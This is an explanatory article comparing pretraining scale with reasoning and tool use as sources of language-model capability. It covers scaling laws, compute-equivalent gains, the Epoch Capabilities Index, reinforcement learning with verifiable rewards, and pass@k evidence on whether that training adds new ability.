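# Reasoning, tool use and scale as sources of AI capability, and how to recognise a real capability threshold

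## What is meant by scale, reasoning and tool use

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to write letters, computer code or proofs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models.

Developers make AI systems more capable in two broad ways. They can train a larger model on more text with more computing power. They can also get more out of a model of a given size by having it reason at length before it answers, giving it tools such as web search or a place to run code, and letting it work in a loop until the task is done. Anyone who predicts the future of AI from the size of training runs needs to know how much reasoning and tools add.

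### How developers make a language model

A model's output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that start out random. Large models have billions of them, and the largest have a trillion or more. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a training program runs the model over a very large body of web pages, books and code. At each token, it compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model picks up grammar and geography without anyone writing them in, because they help with prediction. "Scale" here means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power ("compute") used in pretraining.

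The usual measure for this stage is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", then "like" 0.50, then "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.30, the same as guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives "chocolate" 0.04 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before has a loss of 2.07. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, since people do not always finish a sentence the same way.

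A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training program strengthens whatever led to the better ones. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If three of sixteen attempts at a problem are correct, the update makes attempts like those three more likely.

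People disagree about how much of a finished system's ability comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining creates, and he proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the proposal but objects that loss misses "at least half the picture", since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI concedes part of this objection by accepting that written-out reasoning does not lower a model's loss. A system can therefore get better at its work without its loss falling.

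### Why people came to forecast AI from training compute

The habit of using training compute as a proxy for capability goes back to two papers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The gains were small. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, multiplied the loss by about 0.89, and at that rate halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data, and that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat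 the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same amount of compute. Forecasters could now project chips and budgets years ahead and estimate the loss that would result. According to the research group Epoch AI, writing with authors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, and more of it consistently produced a more capable model.

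The scaling curves, though, describe only loss. The link between lower loss and useful abilities was a separate and less exact observation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the Chinchilla rule at about 20 tokens per parameter and notes that many developers deliberately go far beyond it, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

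### One bug, three ways of working

Suppose customers of a web shop cannot log in if their email address contains a plus sign. A programmer pastes the complaint and the login function into a chat window and asks for a fix.

A model that answers in a single reply writes the corrected function without drafting it first or reviewing it afterwards. Its patch might add a line that permits plus signs, which looks sensible but has no effect because the function already permitted them.

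A reasoning model gets further with the same information. Its developers have trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can trace the address through the system. The browser sends the form, and a decoder unpacks it and turns the plus sign into a space, following an old convention of web forms. "ana+shop" therefore arrives as "ana shop", which matches no account. The model can also propose a fix, find a flaw in it and drop it before it answers. The computing power a trained model uses for this work is called inference compute.

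The phrase "reasoning model" covers several things. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to attribute what followed to any one of them.

The reasoning model has still read only one function. Once it can open files and run commands, it finds the decoder, changes it so that it preserves plus signs, and runs the shop's tests. One test fails because the profile page receives "Ana Silva" as "Ana+Silva" and depends on the old behaviour. The model undoes the change, repairs the login form so that it encodes the plus sign before sending it, and runs the tests again, and they pass. The right fix was in a file that the programmer had never pasted in, and the model could not have found the failing test just by thinking longer about the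 login function.

This cycle of acting, reading the result and choosing the next action is an agent loop. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the way of working, is the scaffold, or harness. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model in OpenAI's coding agent Codex does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends, sometimes after dozens of rounds. The harness also has to manage how much text the model takes in at once, because that amount is limited. The harness is engineered separately from the model, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness does not depend on a particular model. Researchers can therefore change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, or change the model while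 keeping the scaffold fixed, and measure what each contributes.

Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. A benchmark separates models well only near its level of difficulty. Recent models all score close to 100 per cent on an easy benchmark, and older models all score zero on a very hard one. Setters can vary the difficulty of the questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this leaves few questions at each level and makes the results noisy. Most benchmarks stop being informative within months or a few years.

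The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, and a slope for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is then

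score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent and a model at 150 should score 59 per cent. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope of 0.21, so the same two models should score 25 and 72 per cent.

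A fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks used for different models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

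A single ECI score cannot capture all of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low while excelling in its own field. A bigger problem here is that many of the benchmark scores behind the index come from outside sources that did not run every model in the same scaffold, so an ECI score mixes the contribution of the weights with those of reasoning and the set-up. However, the index is fitted without using release dates or training compute, so comparing it with compute is not circular.

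### The argument in four premises

The case that reasoning and tools can outrun scale comes down to four claims.

1. A model's weights alone do not fix what it can do.
2. Reasoning and tools can add as much as a large multiple of pretraining compute would.
3. These gains can arrive faster, or more cheaply, than that multiple of pretraining compute.
4. Forecasts based on pretraining scale alone will therefore misdate important thresholds.

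A model's capability depends on more than its weights. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without them, with no further training. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), complains that the usual tables of benchmark results ignore how long a model is allowed to think. It makes more sense to speak of effective capability, meaning what a model can do with a stated scaffold, set of tools and inference compute budget.

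To say that reasoning is worth "a large multiple" of pretraining, one needs a way to convert between the two. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement in benchmark scores. A rise in scores alone does not show how large that factor is.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published o1-high's base model or its training compute, so both are informed guesses. The evidence from DeepSeek's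 R1-Zero is firmer because its base model is known. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth of its pretraining compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

The conclusion about forecasts requires two assumptions beyond the three claims before it. Suppose a capability threshold, a level of ability at which something changes in practice, lies at 100 times today's pretraining compute, and that this compute grows fourfold a year. The forecast date is then 3.3 years away. If better reasoning and tools are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, only another tenfold increase is needed, and the wait shrinks to 1.7 years. But a forecaster who extrapolated from past models has already counted whatever post-training and tools did for those models, so only gains that are new, or that grow faster relative to pretraining than they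 used to, change the date. The threshold must also be one that reasoning and tools help to reach, which may not be true of a task that depends mainly on stored knowledge. Forecasts can also be wrong about pretraining itself. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026.

Capability gains that don't come from scale alone still require compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute every time a model makes an attempt, including the failed ones. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and expected that reasoning training could soon be the larger part of the total.

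Longer answers use more compute and cost more money. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about fifty times as much compute as a 200-token reply. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model wrote 10.3 million tokens at its lowest effort setting and 54.3 million at its highest to complete the same set of tests. At $50 per million tokens, the cost rises from $515 to $2,715. A single long answer still uses far less compute than a training run. A model of Chinchilla's size would have to write about 420 million answers of 10,000 tokens each to use as much compute as its pretraining did, though a service with many millions of users could plausibly reach that number.

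## Measuring a gain as if it came from more training compute

The argument that reasoning and tools can improve capability more than scale does depends heavily on the compute-equivalent gain, so it matters how researchers estimate it and how far off the estimate can be. Depending on the benchmark, a rise of 29 percentage points, like o1's over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, might match the effect of doubling pretraining compute or of multiplying it by a thousand.

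### From a score to a multiple of compute

The calculation starts with several plain models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which differ mainly in how much pretraining compute they used and which all lack the technique under study. A researcher plots their benchmark scores against their compute and fits a curve. The researcher then takes a model that does have the technique, finds its score on the curve, and reads off the compute at which a plain model would have reached the same score. Dividing that figure by the compute the improved model actually used gives the gain. If f is the fitted curve, P the improved score and C the compute actually used, then

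gain = f⁻¹(P) / C

A logistic curve suits percentage scores because it flattens out near 0% and 100%. Plotting the log-odds of each score, ln(score / (1 − score)), against the logarithm of compute turns the curve into a straight line.

Suppose a plain model scores 40 per cent, and a plain model with ten times the compute scores 60 per cent. The log-odds of these scores are −0.405 and +0.405, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.81. A technique that lifts the smaller model to 60 per cent is therefore equivalent to 10x the compute. Suppose a second technique lifts it to 80 per cent. The log-odds of 80 per cent are 1.386, which is 1.79 above the starting point, or 2.21 tenfold steps. The second technique is therefore equivalent to 10 to the power of 2.21, or about 160x the compute, although it raised the score by only twice as many points as the first.

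| Score after the technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10x |
| 80% | 160x |
| 90% | 1,600x |
| 95% | 13,500x |
| 99% | 1.5 million x |

Near the ceiling, a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated gain. A score on a benchmark with a few hundred questions can easily be off by two points. That puts the gain between 8x and 13x at a score of around 60 per cent, which is tolerable, but between 4,900x and 61,000x at around 95 per cent. Errors in the curve also distort the estimate. If the larger plain model had scored 58 instead of 60 per cent, the estimated gain from the technique that reaches 80 per cent would be 290x instead of 160x. And if 3 per cent of the answer key is wrong, so that the curve should level off at 97 per cent, the gain at a score of 95 per cent rises from 13,500x to about 108,000x.

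The curve is as flat at the bottom as it is at the top, so estimates are most useful when both the plain and the improved model score in the middle.

### The 2023 survey of post-training techniques

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this measure to compare techniques that developers add after pretraining. They used only results from other papers, which seldom included enough models without a given technique to fit a curve. In most cases, they therefore calculated a lower bound by finding a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it, and dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's.

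One of their cases is a verifier for school maths problems. A version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of it, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly, even though the larger model had used about 26 times as much compute in pretraining. On that benchmark, the verifier therefore improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in pretraining compute did.

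The survey covers five kinds of technique. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: examples in the prompt show the model how to reason step by step | About 9x on several tests | None | Up to 10x |
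| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
| Choosing among solutions | The verifier | Over 26x on a maths test | 0.05% | About 200x |
| Better data | Further training on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22x on a coding test | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5x, and many to more than 20x. The one-time compute needed for a technique was typically under 1 per cent of pretraining compute, and about 10 per cent for the most demanding one. These figures leave out human work. One improved verifier needed only 0.001 per cent of pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for it, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

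The headline gains come from the benchmarks where each technique did well. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, improved as much as if it had used more than 3,900 times the training compute when people rated its answers, but its developers had trained it to do well on such ratings. It gained nothing on many ordinary language benchmarks.

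Davidson and colleagues also checked their 9x figure for chain of thought, which came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these was trained on too little data for its size. Scaling up therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made prompting look better. When they repeated the calculation with models from Anthropic, the gain fell to between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight tests. Some of the drop is probably due to the tests, which were mostly less mathematical. On the eighth test, the larger plain model scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the formula gave a meaningless gain of 0.05x. A high figure can come from a strong technique or from a family of models that scaled badly, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

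### The estimate for reasoning models

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models. They fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT models and then placed o1 and related models on it, using GPT-4o as the non-reasoning baseline for each. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain was equivalent to using about 9x the training compute.

The other model family Ho and Berg tested was Anthropic's Claude. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or after reasoning at length ("extended thinking"). The results resembled those for OpenAI's models, with gains between 1x and 100x and a central estimate of around 10x. With pretraining compute growing fourfold a year, that range corresponds to anything from no time saved to more than three years, which is too wide to be of much use to a forecaster beyond the central estimate.

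Claude 3.7 can run with or without extended thinking, which also allows a rough split between the gain from reasoning training and the gain from thinking for longer. Dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it gives the part due to longer thinking, and the two parts came out about equal. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain is about 3.2x from each. Even with extended thinking off, though, Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain attributed to training also comes from longer thinking.

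Extended thinking then multiplies the output by another 10 to 20, so altogether the model writes perhaps 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 did. The compute-equivalent gain leaves this out because it counts only training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a plain model with ten times the training compute would have about 3.2 times the parameters, so each answer would take only about 3.2 times as much compute. Reasoning takes less total compute to reach a given score once, but a service that answers millions of questions a day could use less with the bigger plain model.

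Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran the kind of controlled experiment that Ho and Berg could not. They had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained small models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning answers scored 55.4 per cent, slightly ahead of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the plain answers, which scored 53.6. But the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer, so they took more compute to train on and to produce. At equal compute, the plain models generally did as well or better. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and in models of 7 billion parameters or more.

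This experiment is only indirect evidence about o1, because the small models imitated a stronger model's reasoning, whereas o1 also learned through reinforcement learning. The comparison also counts only the compute used for this additional training, and including the original pretraining would make the larger plain models look more compute-intensive. The experiment does show that, for the same models, reasoning can be worth a several-fold increase in size and also be a poor use of compute, depending on which resources one counts.

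### What could make the estimates wrong

Ho and Berg also guess at the base models of systems other than o1. They think o3 may well have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They treat Claude 3.7 as Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training because Anthropic called Claude 3.7 without extended thinking an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5. If the upgrade also included better data or other changes, the method attributes their effects to reasoning and overestimates the gain.

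Other improvements can also push the estimate down. Newer GPT models had both more compute and better training methods than older ones. Fitting a curve to their scores attributes the whole improvement to compute, which overstates the effect of compute and so understates how much a plain model would need to match o1. Ho and Berg warn that this could lead to underestimating the gain, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

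The gain also varies by task. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks on which it could compare reasoning and plain models, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Claude 3.7's gain was four times as large on a mock maths competition as on GPQA Diamond. Scores hardly changed on GeoBench, in which a model works out where a photograph was taken, or on a benchmark of creative fiction.

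A likely explanation is that a computer can check a maths answer but not the quality of a story, so developers can train models directly to get maths right. But this doesn't explain every result. On AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, o1 outscored GPT-4.5, a plain model known for its writing and probably trained with more compute. Boizard and colleagues found that the form of the answer mattered more than the subject. In law, code and physics, reasoning helped more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

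Most benchmarks use closed questions with checkable answers, so an average over them tends to overstate what reasoning adds to ordinary work. The 10 per cent figure may be skewed for the same reason. A collection with more tasks like editing a letter, where OpenAI reportedly saw minimal improvement from an early version of o1, would probably contain more failures.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that a 10x gain from reasoning and a 20x gain from tools would usually combine to much less than 200x, because techniques often fix the same mistakes. In their data on AlphaCode, a system that writes competition programs, a series of improvements raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.4 per cent, and adding one more left it at 12.2. Minerva is a version of PaLM with further training on scientific text. Letting it write many solutions and submit the most common answer raised its estimated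 gain from 5x to 6x on one maths benchmark and from 1,700x to 1.2 million x on a harder one. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausibly high and attribute this to the simple curve used to calculate them. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the data were insufficient to show how well techniques combine and that experiments would be needed to find out.

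A gain can also change with the size of the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with chess and maths, that models pretrained for longer improved faster under reinforcement learning. A gain equivalent to 10x the training compute at GPT-4o's scale may therefore not be equivalent to 10x at another scale.

The measure has no meaning for some tools, because no amount of pretraining lets a model run a program or look up this morning's share price. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and lists long reasoning, along with tools, among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That seems too strong for reasoning. A larger model without long reasoning does get more GPQA questions right, so it makes sense to ask how much larger it would have to be to match a reasoning model,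 even if the answer is rough. For an agent that repairs software by running its tests, comparing two scaffolds on the same model is more informative than comparing the agent with a hypothetical, much larger model that can't run the tests.

### Newer estimates

The 10x figure is well over a year old and describes the first generation of reasoning models. *AI software progress*, which lists Epoch AI's work on the subject up to September 2026, contains no later estimate of the same kind. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey from Epoch AI, Ho still gives roughly 10x for early reasoning models.

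More recent work mostly estimates how much improvements in software and data together reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability each year. Ho's best guess is a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x. If that is right, reasoning added about as much as one ordinary year of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year by tracking which model reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. That rate measures how quickly followers can catch up, and they can train on stronger models' answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

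In October, Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress still differed by a factor of ten. For post-training in particular, Ho says outsiders can't work out a reliable trend because developers publish too little about the compute they use.

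## How reasoning raises performance

A reasoning model outperforms the plain model it came from because its developers have trained it further and because it writes much more before it answers. The developer pays for the training once, but the extra writing costs money on every task. Ho and Berg split the 10x gain evenly between the training and the extra writing, but this split was only rough because the trained model wrote longer answers even with extended thinking turned off.

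### Training on answers that a computer can check

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many developers use a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For example, a model might train on the problem "How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7?", whose answer is 128. One round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several solutions, say sixteen. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
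2. A program compares each final answer with 128 and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It ignores the working.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the solution's "advantage".
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

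The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of the sixteen solutions are right, the average is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each right solution then has an advantage of +2.08 and each wrong one −0.48. If thirteen are right, the advantages are +0.48 and −2.08, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one.

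Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the update also strengthens a false step in a solution that happened to reach the correct answer, 128. Over many problems, training strengthens steps that usually lead to right answers more than steps that rarely do.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a long run of this kind at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They started with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and used about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic and following instructions. In a typical round, the model wrote sixteen solutions to each of 256 problems. To keep training stable, they capped the incentive to change any token's probability by much in one round. After about 16,000 hours of GPU time, first-attempt scores had risen by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from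 correcting the format of the answers, which the original model had got wrong even on simple arithmetic.

A problem has no effect on the weights when all sixteen solutions fail, because every reward is 0, and so are the average and every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems on which the model most needs to learn something new. A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of its attempts has only a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of sixteen.

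### Does the training add ability?

If the training can only strengthen solutions the model already produces, it may make existing ability more reliable without adding any. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends a version of this view. It compares the pretrained model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team brings to the first race, and post-training to the aerodynamic changes that make the same car much faster by the end of the season. The opposing view is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

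To test this, researchers measure what the base model (the model before this training) can do at its best. They use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves seven of them on 70 per cent of attempts and never solves the other three. The average score on a single attempt has risen from 10 to 49 per cent. With sixteen attempts per problem, the base model solves 81 per cent of the problems and the trained model 70 per cent. With 64 attempts, the base model solves almost all of them, while the trained model still solves 70 per cent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, even though it can solve fewer problems.

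Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base and trained versions of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths, coding and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

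The base models were probably not just guessing. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved, and for 24 of 25 they found at least one with valid reasoning. The coding results showed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests. In a check of only two problems, they also found that the trained model's solutions were among the texts the base model was most likely to write.

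Distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range. The distilled model in this study beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the small models could learn new things that ordinary reinforcement learning had not taught them.

Two small replications from November 2026 had conflicting results but reached the same conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 30 maths problems. The trained model beat the base model at 1, 4 and 16 attempts but fell behind it at 64. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this is weak evidence by itself. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on school maths. Its first-attempt score rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from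 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. Bangera and Gupta still call this sharpening, partly because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake did not become clearer during training. But their result is evidence against the claim that training narrows what a model can solve.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short and too narrow. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this argument to ProRL, an NVIDIA project that trained a small model for thousands of steps on varied tasks. The model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) resumed its training with 512 solutions per problem instead of 16, and its maths scores began to rise again. Larger groups may help by shrinking the blind spot. If the model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, a group of 512 contains a success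 more than 99 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues had raised the group size only from 8 to 32, which helped slightly.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model saw in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with its base model. On competition maths, the base model caught up when both had 64 attempts at each problem, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On Zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, reinforcement learning clearly extended the range of puzzles the model could solve. Web pages and books contain a great deal of maths but probably few such puzzles, so the base model had less existing ability for the training to bring out.

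In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model could solve rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a stronger model's worked solutions to twenty of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions are a small amount of distillation, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Partial credit may serve the same purpose without a stronger model. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved at first, once the rewards were fine-grained enough.

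Some researchers have looked for signs of new skills in models' internal features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that appear only after training and presents them as direct evidence of new reasoning. Its examples respond to phrases such as "we can write" or to the template for a final answer, so they seem to reflect how the model sets out a solution more than any new mathematical ability.

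The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because on long problems there is no sharp line between having an ability and succeeding very rarely. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete all twenty about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for any experiment to find. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the solution 36 per cent of the time. Training has then made a practically impossible task feasible, even though every step was already within the base model's ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning builds new composite skills out of sub-tasks the model could already do.

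For ordinary reinforcement learning on small models in familiar subjects, Yue and colleagues seem mostly right. Later results suggest that the limit they found depends partly on the training recipe and shifts with more attempts, less familiar tasks or a little guidance. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest reinforcement learning runs at the leading companies. Even if training only sharpened abilities the base model already had, there would still be much to gain. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms, every trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts.

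### Longer chains, voting and repeated sampling

A trained model can also do better by using more compute on a task, most simply by writing a longer chain of reasoning. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can't work through a problem with many dependent steps in the calculation for the first token of an answer. Writing the steps down lets the model do more calculation, keep a record of intermediate results, and go back when one of them turns out to be wrong.

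In voting, the model makes many separate attempts at a problem, say fifty, and a program returns the most common final answer. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40 per cent of attempts reach the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered, a vote over enough attempts will almost always select the right one. But if 45 per cent give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to return it.

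Repeated sampling with a checker can work even when right answers are rare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success on each attempt, p, is 2 per cent, ten attempts give an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Voting among the answers would not help here, because the right answer would appear only about twice in a hundred attempts.

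The 87 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in a hundred attempts is useful only if the right answer can be recognised. When a program must pass a set of tests, running them shows whether it does. With an essay or a medical opinion, someone has to find the two or so good answers among the hundred. A fallible checker helps less than one might expect. In 10,000 attempts at a success rate of 2 per cent, 200 are right and 9,800 wrong. A checker that accepts all the right answers and 1 per cent of the wrong ones lets through 98 wrong answers, so about two thirds of what it accepts is right. If it accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones, only 17 per cent of what it accepts is right.

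The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark's average score in it can mislead. A model may score 2 per cent because it always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the rest. Its score would still be 2 per cent after a hundred attempts at each problem.

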